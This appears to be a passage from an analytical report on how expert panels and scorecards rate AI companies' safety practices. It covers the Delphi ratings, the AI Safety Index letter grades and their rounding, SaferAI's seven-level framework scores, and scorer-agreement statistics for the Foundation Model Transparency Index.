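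Of the experts' 2,285 answers, 56% were "strongly agree" and 30% were "somewhat agree". Only 5% were at the midpoint, under 5% expressed any disagreement, and 4% were "I don't know". Forty-seven of the 51 experts strongly agreed with assessing risks before releasing a model.

This doesn't prove that the experts were lenient. Most of the practices were probably good ideas, since Schuett and colleagues had drawn the list from what companies already did or planned and from specialists' proposals. The researchers also suspect that the abstract wording made agreement easier. An expert can strongly agree that companies should commission outside audits without saying who should do them, how often, or at what cost.

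But it is hard to tell from the answers which of the popular practices matter most. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five highest means ran from 1.76 to 1.90, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.09. The scale worked better for less popular proposals, such as notifying other AI companies before a release, which had a mean of 0.44 and answers at every level. Extra levels would help only at the top, for example by dividing "strongly agree" into "useful" and "essential".

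The "I don't know" option was useful for the item "enterprise risk management". Thirteen experts chose this option, probably because they didn't recognise the term, and those who gave a rating averaged 1.00. If all 13 had chosen the midpoint instead, the mean would have fallen to 0.75, and readers would have mistaken unfamiliarity with the term for lukewarm support.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. The experts could answer on a five-level agreement scale or choose one of two separate options, "I don't know" and "not feasible". Experts who thought a measure was technically premature could choose "not feasible" instead of giving it a low rating for effectiveness. At most 9% did so for any measure.

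Agreement was still high but varied more. Depending on the risk, it ranged from 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, and from 51% to 78% for halting work at risk thresholds set by a third party. The researchers had told experts to assume that the law required every measure and a competent regulator enforced it. This keeps doubts about enforcement from pulling ratings towards the middle, but it also means the ratings overstate what the measures would achieve in practice.

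Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to pick the best combination of ten measures. This required experts to prioritize, which an agreement scale does not. Almost two-thirds included outside audits before release. The researchers recommend eight measures, partly because more than 40% of experts selected each one. That threshold is only slightly above the 37% expected for each measure if experts had picked ten of the 27 at random.

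### Ratings in later use

Researchers have already used the Delphi ratings to judge what companies disclose. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of the 24 risks. They checked whether companies acknowledged the risks that experts considered most severe, the risks their industries were most vulnerable to, and the risks the companies were most responsible for addressing.

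For severity of harm, the disclosure study used the median expert's probability of "severe or catastrophic" harm. This keeps some of the Delphi study's detail about the upper end of the distribution, but merging the two levels puts an accident that kills a few hundred people in the same class as human extinction.

For vulnerability, it reduced each industry's ratings to a median. Without AI welfare, the 100 largest companies and 23 risks make 2,300 pairs. Of these, 1,183 (51%) are rated at the midpoint, "moderately vulnerable", 813 are "extremely vulnerable", and only 253 are at the level between. Half of the 100 companies, including Nestlé, Saudi Aramco and the chipmaker Intel, belong to one broad Delphi sector that covers farming, mining, construction and manufacturing. Most of the midpoint ratings therefore probably come from about 20 medians, each counted 50 times, which makes them weaker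 evidence of central tendency bias than 1,183 separate judgements would be.

The disclosure study found that each extra level of vulnerability was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged a risk. This estimate assumes that the levels are evenly spaced and that the median ratings have no error. Experts disagreed most about the moderately vulnerable industries, so many companies may have been assigned the wrong level, which would tend to make the relationship look weaker than it is. For responsibility, the study used mean ratings and found no apparent relationship with acknowledgement. However, the mean ratings for companies that deploy AI ranged only from 3.7 to 4.7 across the risks, which may be too little variation to reveal a relationship.

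The paper proposes that large companies should have to report on the risks their industries are vulnerable to, with the Delphi ratings as a starting point. If a regulator required reports only from industries with a median rating of 4 or more, an industry that 45% of experts rated 4 or 5 would be exempt. The regulator could instead use the share of experts who chose the top two levels, and look more closely at any industry where the panel was nearly evenly split.

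## Expert panels that give AI companies letter grades

The expert panel behind the *AI Safety Index* gives letter grades to named companies, so its ratings can offend particular companies, unlike ratings of "AI developers" in general. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, has published four editions since December 2024, the latest in July 2026. Two-thirds of the grades in the latest edition are Ds and Fs, but this is weak evidence against central tendency bias because the published grades are averages, which show little about how each reviewer used the scale.

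### From evidence to a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, each covering a single topic, such as whether outside experts test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Existential Safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

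Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Each reviewer covered only the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter per domain. Reviewers decided how much each indicator should count. Their instructions described absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A.

The Future of Life Institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the usual US scale, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. That makes 13 levels, with C+ in the middle. Neighbouring levels are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except that an F is 0.7 below a D−. Staff average the reviewers' numbers within each domain and then average the six domains with equal weight, so the ten indicators for Information Sharing count for as much in total as the four for Existential Safety.

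The Summer 2025 edition also printed the domain scores, so readers can see how the overall grades were calculated. Future of Life Institute reviewers gave Anthropic average domain scores of 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7. The mean of these is 2.64, and Anthropic's overall grade was a C+.

### Where the 54 grades fall

Nine companies and six domains make 54 published grades in the Summer 2026 edition. None is in the A range.

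| Domain | B range | C range | D range | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Current Harms | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Information Sharing | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 6 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

The grades cluster near the bottom of the scale, and the nine overall scores average 1.27, about a D+. If reviewers routinely used the middle of the scale to avoid trouble, we would expect higher grades. But low grades don't rule out central tendency bias, because the bias depends on what the companies deserved. A reviewer who gives a D to a company that deserves an F has still moved towards the middle.

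In the Existential Safety domain, for example, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and one called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. Perhaps the reviewers were reluctant to fail the best companies on the list. But the grades may also be right, because two of the domain's four indicators concern safety research and support for outside researchers, where these companies have a record.

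A published F also doesn't mean that every reviewer gave an F. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 comes from six domain scores that add up to about 2. Its only grade above an F is a D− for Information Sharing, which contributed at most 1. The rest must come from the five domains where its published grade is an F, so at least one reviewer gave it a higher grade in at least one of them.

The older domain scores are more informative. In Summer 2025, seven of the 11 Fs had an average of exactly 0, which is possible only if every reviewer who graded that company in that domain gave an F. Those reviewers were clearly willing to use the lowest grade. Most of these cases were easy, however, because the company had published little or nothing to grade. It is harder to give an F to a company with a long but unconvincing safety framework than to one with no framework.

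The Fs also hide differences between companies. Six companies received an F for Existential Safety in Summer 2026, including Meta, which reviewers praised for starting to engage with the risks of advanced AI, and Mistral, which they considered the most dismissive. This floor effect would remain even if every reviewer were accurate.

### Disagreement hidden in the averages

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, but readers can infer some of them from the Summer 2025 scores. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) scored 0.35 in Risk Assessment. Two reviewers could produce that score if one gave a D− and the other an F, but one or three reviewers could not.

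If two reviewers graded this domain, their grades for the leading companies differed by at least a full letter. The closest pair of grades that averages to OpenAI's 2.2 is a B− and a C−, and the closest pair for DeepMind's 1.8 is a C+ and a D+.

The same reasoning suggests at least two reviewers each for Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, and Governance and Accountability, and at least three for Existential Safety. In Information Sharing, all seven scores were exact grade values, so a single reviewer could have produced them. A reader who knows that the edition had a panel of six experts would probably not guess that a domain grade might rest on one or two opinions.

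Assigning different reviewers to different domains makes it risky to compare grades across domains, because one domain may have had stricter reviewers than another. Comparisons between companies within a domain don't have this problem, because the same reviewers grade every company. The arrangement may also limit the halo effect, since a reviewer's general impression of a company can affect only the domains that reviewer grades.

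### What fine steps do at the boundaries

Anthropic's overall score in Summer 2026 was 2.66, just 0.04 below a B− (2.7), but it got a C+ (2.3). All nine overall grades in the table are consistent with rounding down, meaning that a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's value.

Rounding to the nearest letter would have changed six of the nine grades.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
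|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of the report's key findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Only Mistral would have failed if the scores had been rounded to the nearest letter instead of down. Rounding down is legitimate, but it makes the published letters lower than the reviewers' average opinion, and the effect is largest at the bottom of the scale because the gap between D− and F is wide.

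The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the summary of overall rankings, with the same score of 2.28 in both places. This may be a slip, and an easy one to make when the score is 0.02 from a grade boundary. If two reviewers graded each domain, one of them could have closed that gap by raising OpenAI's grade one step in one domain, for example from a C to a C+.

The scorecard also has arrows for companies whose letter grade has changed since the previous edition. OpenAI has a downward arrow because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which crossed a grade boundary. DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither has an arrow because neither crossed a boundary. Readers who rely on the arrows will conclude that OpenAI got worse and the other two didn't, even though their scores fell more.

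A grade boundary also separated OpenAI from DeepMind on Existential Safety in Summer 2025. OpenAI scored 0.67 and got an F, while DeepMind scored 0.77 and got a D−. The scores are only 0.1 apart, but the letters are 0.7 apart. If three reviewers graded both companies, one reviewer choosing a D+ instead of a D would account for the whole difference in scores. The Future of Life Institute discussed the F as a drop in OpenAI's grade, citing the loss of safety researchers. That criticism may be fair, and reviewers did describe DeepMind's safety documentation as "well thought out".

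Removing the pluses and minuses would not solve the problem. If the panel published whole letters and kept rounding down, OpenAI would be well within the C range, but Anthropic's score would have to rise by 0.34 before its grade improved. Publishing the score with a range around it would be better, because readers could see that 2.28 and 2.31 are practically the same.

### From one edition to the next

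In the first edition, in 2024, seven reviewers used 42 indicators to grade six companies. United Nations University reported that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C. The table gives the overall scores from the three editions since.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
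| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The top three have kept their order, and Anthropic's overall score has barely moved, partly because changes in the domain grades cancelled out. For the eight companies graded in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the Summer 2026 edition, 35 of the 48 domain grades changed. Eighteen moved by one step, 14 by two and three by three. Anthropic rose one step in four domains but fell two steps in Risk Assessment and one in Information Sharing.

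Scores further down the list have been much less stable. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in Winter 2025 and then fell most of the way back. In the Winter edition, the scores of Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek were within 0.15 of one another, but in the summer editions before and after, they were spread over about 0.85. Either these companies became similar for a few months or the Winter panel distinguished less sharply between them.

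The published figures can't separate these explanations, because too much else changed. Two reviewers joined for the Winter edition, and two left and one joined for the next. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 and then to 37, and the last two added cover safety incidents and military use. The companies also changed. xAI, for example, failed to answer the survey for the first time in 2026, and answering it is one of the Information Sharing indicators. The new panel could have regraded a few companies on the previous edition's evidence, which would have shown how much of the movement came from the panel.

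Rankings exaggerate these movements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In the Winter edition, fourth and sixth place were only 0.07 points apart, so the companies' starting positions meant very little. The drop in xAI's score from 1.17 to 0.65 is better evidence of a change than its rank.

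### Gaps that reviewer disagreement could explain

The gap needed to distinguish two companies depends on how much the reviewers disagree, which we can estimate roughly from the Summer 2025 scores. Four domains seem to have had two reviewers each, giving 28 averages. If we take the closest pair of grades that fits each average, the reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of about 0.33. This is probably too low, because it assumes that the reviewers agreed as closely as the averages allow. Differences in severity push the estimate up, though, and these cancel when the same people grade both companies. A standard deviation of 0.7, used in the earlier example of seven graders, is a reasonable high estimate.

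If each domain has two reviewers and their errors are independent, the overall scores of two equally good companies would differ by more than 0.27 one time in twenty on the low estimate, and by more than 0.56 on the high estimate. Using three reviewers per domain would reduce both figures by about a fifth. A halo effect would raise them, because a reviewer's error about a company would recur in every domain that reviewer graded.

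In the Summer 2026 ranking, only the 0.69 gap between DeepMind and Meta is clearly large enough to separate neighbouring companies. The Future of Life Institute had already described a clear divide between the top three companies and the rest, and DeepMind led the fourth-placed company by 0.53 and 0.91 in the two earlier editions. Because the gap persisted when the panel changed, the evidence for it is more convincing than a single test result would be.

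Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI and Meta's lead of 0.44 over Z.ai pass on the low estimate but not on the high one. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over DeepMind is borderline even on the low estimate. The repeated order of the top three suggests that the panel sees a real difference between them, but four reviewers served on all three panels and may have kept their opinions. The remaining gaps, from 0.01 to 0.22, are too small to support a ranking. Reviewers may disagree less about companies near the bottom of the scale, which would make those gaps a little more trustworthy, but nothing published shows that they do.

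None of this accounts for errors that the reviewers share because they all read the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

The organisers could settle much of this without naming anyone:

- The number of reviewers in each domain, and the spread of their grades for each company, would allow readers to calculate which gaps exceed the disagreement.
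- A count of all the individual letters, pooled across reviewers, would show whether anyone gives As and how often reviewers choose a C.
- A code for each reviewer, kept the same across domains and editions, would let analysts separate severity from caution and check for halo.

The code carries some risk because the seven names are public, and a reader might match a harsh set of grades to a well-known critic. Reviewers who feared this might grade more cautiously, which would create the bias the data were meant to detect. The first two items carry much less risk. Even all three would not reveal whether the whole panel grades cautiously. Detecting that would require vignettes like V-Dem's.

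### A six-tier rubric for safety frameworks

In 2024 Alaga and colleagues proposed a different grading rubric, which covers only safety frameworks. It has seven criteria, such as whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether the people carrying it out have enough time, money and independence. Graders use 21 indicators as a guide and give each criterion a letter from A to F, which combines three tests.

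| Grade | How far the framework meets the criterion | What needs improving | Whether the effort matches the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully | Only marginal points | Clearly |
| B | Mostly | Minor areas | Apparently |
| C | In its core aspects | Notable areas | Just short |
| D | Partially | Major areas | No |
| E | Minimally | Weaknesses that put the whole in question | Clearly not |
| F | Not at all | Almost every part | Far from it |

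The written tests are an advantage over a bare letter because two graders who disagree can see which test they disagree on. But the rubric has no rule for a framework that earns different grades on different tests. For example, a framework that meets the core of a criterion and needs only minor improvements would get a C on the first test and a B on the second. The third test also depends on how dangerous the grader thinks AI is, so two people who read a framework the same way may still grade it differently.

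Alaga and colleagues warn that the middle tiers are the hardest to tell apart, since differences in quality may be smaller there than at the ends. The third test doesn't help much at the bottom either, where a grader has to distinguish effort that is "not commensurate" with the stakes from effort that is "clearly not" or "far from" commensurate. These phrases differ only in emphasis, so a concrete example for each tier would probably keep graders more consistent.

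The paper illustrates the rubric with invented grades for five imaginary frameworks. Of the 35 grades, 22 are a D or an E and only one is an A. The invented grades fit the paper's view that first versions of safety frameworks will probably be inadequate. If graders share that expectation, shrinkage would make their grades cluster at D or E rather than in the middle of the scale.

The paper suggests three ways to apply the rubric. A survey would ideally have more than 20 experts, far more than seem to grade any domain of the Index. A Delphi study would let experts revise their grades after a workshop. An audit would give graders confidential documents and interviews with staff, so only it could correct errors caused by misleading public documents, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

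Unlike the Index, the rubric doesn't produce an overall grade. Alaga and colleagues point out that a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had As for everything else. They expect readers to average the grades anyway, so they suggest a possible formula that multiplies scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. Multiplying stops a company from offsetting a zero in one area with high marks elsewhere. But the weights have no effect on comparisons, because they change every framework's score by the same factor. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise the effectiveness score to a higher power.

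Nobody appears to have published grades that use the rubric. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by experts from industry, government and universities, lists the paper among its references, but this doesn't show that anyone has tested the rubric. The Index takes the indicators for its own Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI. The rubric's reliability will be unknown until several people independently use it to grade the same real frameworks.

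### The case for and against one expert letter

The best reason to ask an expert for a single letter grade is that some pieces of evidence have to be interpreted together. In Summer 2026, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. They also noticed that Google's conduct on policy didn't match the public statements of DeepMind's chief executive. A list of separate indicators could record both facts in each case, but someone would still have to judge whether one undermines the other.

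Experts can also give more weight to the areas they consider most important. One reviewer in Summer 2025 put extra weight on how companies treat and govern risks, reasoning that understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. With fixed equal weights, a company could get a good grade for describing risks thoroughly even if nobody was in charge of managing them.

Letter grades are also easy to understand. Fortune (2025) called the Winter edition a report card that companies wouldn't want to put on the fridge, and reported that every company got a D or an F for existential safety. If embarrassment is supposed to make companies improve, the public has to hear about the results, and few newspapers would report that a company met 14 of 37 indicators.

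However, free weighting makes it hard to know what a grade means. Two reviewers may agree on every fact but give a B and a D because one cares about published policies and the other about past conduct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that flexible weighting may cause inconsistencies. Companies get written recommendations, but they can't tell how much following each one would raise their grades. For example, the panel wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group, but OpenAI doesn't know whether doing so would raise its Safety Frameworks grade by one step or three.

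Reviewers also differ in how they treat missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. The scorecard has no mark for "cannot tell", so readers can't distinguish a company that treats whistleblowers badly from one the reviewers knew almost nothing about.

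The panel could keep the benefits of expert judgement and make the weighting visible. After grading a domain, each reviewer could divide 100 points among its indicators according to how much each had influenced the grades. People don't always know what influenced them, so the answers would be approximate. But if one reviewer gave 60 points to a company's record and another gave 60 to its written policy, readers would at least know that the two disagreed about what matters rather than about the facts.

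## Scoring AI companies criterion by criterion

An organiser can replace one broad grade with dozens of narrow questions, have an expert mark each answer on a coarse scale, and add up the marks. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, gives the scorer no middle level to fall back on. The total can still separate companies finely, because 100 yes-or-no marks have 101 possible totals, while a letter scale from F to A+ has only 13 grades.

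### When coarse marks make a fine total

The 101 possible totals are useful only if the items differ from one another. If every company that met one item met all the others, the only totals would be 0 and 100, and a single item would give the same information. If instead meeting one item made a company no more likely to meet another, and companies met 40% of items on average, nearly all would score between 30 and 50, and a different list of 100 items would rank them differently. A good list has items that reflect something in common, such as a company's willingness to disclose, without repeating one another.

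An item's effect on the ranking also depends on how many companies meet it. With 12 companies, an item that all of them meet adds a point to every total and can't affect the ranking. An item that only one company meets separates 11 of the 66 pairs of companies, and an item that six meet separates 36.

A scorer's errors on different items largely cancel out if they are independent. If a scorer has a 5% chance of getting each of 100 items wrong, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Suppose instead that the items fall into ten groups of ten, with each group scored from a single document. If the scorer has a 5% chance of overlooking each document, and gets all ten of its items wrong when that happens, the expected number of wrong marks is still five, but the standard deviation rises to about 7 points.

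### SaferAI's seven levels

SaferAI uses more than two levels for each criterion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on each of 65 weighted criteria. The totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers call them aspirational, so the low totals don't show that the scorers were harsh.

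Each mark is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, so the steps are smaller at the ends than in the middle. Stelling and colleagues argue that scorers need more precision to distinguish a missing subject from a barely mentioned one than to distinguish two middling treatments. The published marks can be used to test this. The shares in the table are approximate.

| Level | How far the framework addresses the criterion | Share of the 780 marks |
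|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not at all | 42% |
| 10% | Barely | 20% |
| 25% | Partially | 17% |
| 50% | Moderately | 13% |
| 75% | Well | 6% |
| 90% | Excellently | 2% |
| 100% | To the highest possible standard | One mark |

The scorers often used the extra level near the bottom, 10, but hardly ever used the one near the top. Even so, having a separate 10 matters little to the totals. Merging it with 0 would remove only about 2% of the variance in the marks, because the two levels are so close together. Merging 25 with 50 would remove about 8%, more than merging any other pair of neighbours.

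The most important distinction is therefore in the middle of the scale, and scorers also find it hard to make. Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp. Adding a level halfway between 25 and 50 wouldn't make it sharper, but a company would then lose about 12 points on that criterion in a doubtful case, instead of 25.

The wording of the end levels may explain why the scorers gave 0 so freely and 100 only once. Scorers can check whether a framework fails to mention a subject, which earns a 0, but a 100 requires "exceptional depth, rigor, and forward-thinking", and a careful scorer could nearly always imagine something better. This looks like the end-aversion that Berk described, although few frameworks may deserve a 100 anyway. The one 100 went to Anthropic for how often it evaluates its models, which is unusually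 easy to check.

A framework can also reach the 10% level on a subject just by mentioning it. One that gave each of the 65 subjects a sentence, without committing to anything, would score about 10% overall, more than Cohere did.

### One scorer at a time

One researcher first marked risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another marked risk governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every mark, and the team revised the marks until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for each mark and the passages it rests on, so a company that objects to a mark of 25 can see what to dispute. The *AI Safety Index* doesn't publish this information for its letter grades.

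However, they publish no agreement statistic, and this process could not easily have produced one, because the reviewers checked marks that a colleague had already given and justified instead of marking the same framework independently. A reviewer who would have given a 50 may accept a well-argued 25.

Dividing the work also makes it harder to compare the four areas. Governance has 20 of the 65 criteria but about two-thirds of the marks of 75% or more. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still developing. That is plausible, but the researcher who first marked governance may also have been more willing to give high marks.

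Small differences between the totals mean little. If one mark in six is wrong by 25 points, and the errors are independent, the totals of two equally good frameworks will differ by more than about 4 points one time in twenty. By that standard, Anthropic and OpenAI (33%) are clearly ahead of G42, an Emirati company in third place with 24%. The next six companies, from Meta at 21% to NVIDIA at 16%, are too close to rank confidently. G42's score also needs some caution because, as the paper discloses, SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

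Stelling and colleagues also combine the highest mark on each criterion into an imaginary framework that scores 51%, although the paper gives 52% and 54% elsewhere. They conclude that companies could nearly triple the median score by copying one another's best practices. The imaginary framework's true score is probably lower, because the highest of 12 marks is more likely than the others to contain an error in the company's favour.

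### One hundred yes-or-no indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its use after release. Scores averaged 40.69 and ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

This wide range shows that the indicators are correlated. If every company had an independent 41% chance of meeting each indicator, the totals would have a standard deviation of about 5. The actual standard deviation is about 24, which implies an average correlation between indicators of at least .2. With 100 indicators, that correlation gives the total an internal consistency above .95.

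Some indicators contribute little to the ranking. All 13 companies meet the same four, including one on publishing terms of use. No company meets the indicator on measuring overlap between a model's training and test data. IBM alone meets six others, which separate it from the rest but don't help rank the other 12.

Giving every indicator one point still weights topics unequally, because some topics have more indicators than others. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquires its training data, while one covers whether it discloses a policy for protecting whistleblowers. A reader who cares more about whistleblowers than about data would need to reweight the published marks.

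### Estimating kappa from the average score

Two members of the team independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks, compared with 85.3% in the 2024 edition and 85.2% in 2023. Wan and colleagues don't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but the average score is enough for a rough estimate.

If both scorers awarded points at the final average rate of 40.69%, they would match by chance on 0.407² + 0.593², or 51.7%, of marks. Kappa is then

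(0.894 − 0.517) / (1 − 0.517) = 0.78

The scorers probably awarded fewer points at first than the final scores show, because the companies' replies later raised the scores by 9.71 points on average. If the scorers initially awarded about 31% of the points, kappa is 0.75. Both estimates assume that the two scorers were equally generous. The same calculation with the final averages from the earlier editions gives a kappa of about 0.70 for 2024 and 0.68 for 2023.

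Clearer indicators may explain the improvement, since they leave two scorers less to disagree about. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter and more specific. Under one old indicator, a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The replacement requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

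The new indicators also make it hard to interpret the fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. But a company that disclosed the same things in both years could also have lost points under the new indicators. The list of companies changed too.

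### Evidence that both scorers missed

The agreement rate doesn't show whether both scorers missed the same evidence. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the team wrote reports for the other six from public documents. For those six, the team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search for information. On average, the agent found relevant information the team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and it missed information the team had found for eight. The team used the findings from both searches.

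The companies' replies suggest that important gaps remained. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The scorers' mistakes probably mattered much less. If each scorer erred independently and at the same rate, 138 disagreements imply an error rate of 5.6%, and the error in one scorer's total would have a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

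Scorers record missing evidence as a 0, so the resulting errors tend to lower a company's total, and adding more indicators won't cancel them out. A company that can spare staff to answer the researchers therefore has an advantage over an equally open company that ignores them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in.

### What a yes-or-no mark leaves out

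A yes-or-no mark can't show how well a company meets an indicator. Nine companies get the point for disclosing which agent protocols (standards that let AI agents connect to tools and to one another) their models support. One of them, Alibaba, publishes openly licensed code with worked examples, while some of the others only name the protocols.

A near miss also gets the same 0 as no disclosure. If companies narrowly miss some indicators and narrowly meet others, the losses and gains roughly balance over 100 marks, but not for a company that consistently meets indicators only in part. That company would score close to 0 under a strict standard and close to 100 under a slightly looser one, when a middling score would describe it best. SaferAI's scores of 25 and 50 can record a half-measure, but raters then have to agree on which of the two it deserves.

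Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no marks for the White House commitments because they expected narrower criteria to leave less to the scorers' judgement, though they concede that the format may lose valuable information. Their scorers still agreed much less often than those of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the same estimation method puts their kappa at only about 0.51.

The wording of the commitments is the most likely reason the scorers disagreed. Wang and colleagues took each indicator word for word from the White House text, so their scorers had to decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team or takes steps to "advance privacy". The researchers worked out more specific criteria as disagreements appeared. Writing those criteria first and testing them on two or three companies would probably have prevented many of the disagreements.

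A yes can also hide contrary evidence. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited companies for constructive steps even when other conduct contradicted those steps. This rule is at least consistent, but an expert giving a broad grade could have weighed the two facts against each other.

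Companies can get points for duties that don't apply to them. Eight of the 16 companies make no audio or image models, and all eight got full marks on the four indicators for watermarking such content. Those four points are worth 13.3% of the total, as much as Apple scored on all 30 indicators. Marking these indicators "not applicable" and leaving them out of the company's average would have solved this.

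### A kappa that rests on seven ratings

A reported kappa can look reassuring even when it is based on only a few ratings. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI systems while they are in use, such as checking customers' identities or limiting how many requests they can make. The scale has four levels of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A second rater independently rated seven of the 20, chosen at random, and agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one level on the other two. Kappa was 0.74 with quadratic weights and 0.53 unweighted.

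Weighted kappa is 0.26 below 1, and each of the two differences accounts for half of that gap. If the second rater had agreed with Ansari on one more rating, weighted kappa would have been about 0.87. If they had differed by a single level on one more rating, it would have been about 0.61. Both figures assume that the disagreement expected by chance stays fixed, although it would change slightly. Ansari reports that the estimate is sensitive to the small sample and the choice of weights, and warns against reading too much into it.

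Changing one of the 1,300 marks in the Foundation Model Transparency Index would move its kappa by less than 0.002. SaferAI could get a useful estimate of scorer agreement from far fewer marks. If a new scorer independently marked a random 100 of its 780 cases and matched the published level on 80, the true rate of agreement would probably be between about 72% and 88%.

### Why Meta beats Google on one scorecard

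SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but other scorecards rank Google DeepMind above Meta. The table includes figures from AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues.

| Scorecard | Evidence scored | Google or Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework only | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Wider safety practices | 20% | 5% |
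| *AI Safety Index*, Summer 2026 | Public documents, test results, news and survey answers | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own public disclosures up to the end of 2024 | 76.7% | 66.7% |

Google also scores higher than Meta in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where Meta now comes last of the six companies scored in all three editions.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to the scope of their scoring, which gives credit only for what a framework commits a company to do, not for safety research or reports on particular models. Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models might cause a catastrophe and how the company will monitor them after release, while DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

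But changing the scale or the weights could also reverse such a narrow lead. SaferAI's published marks can be rescored to test this without changing the evidence. If every mark above 0 counted as a yes, DeepMind would lead Meta by 45 criteria to 40. If only marks of 50% or more counted, the two companies would be within one criterion of each other. If the seven levels were kept but all 65 criteria were weighted equally, Meta would stay narrowly ahead.

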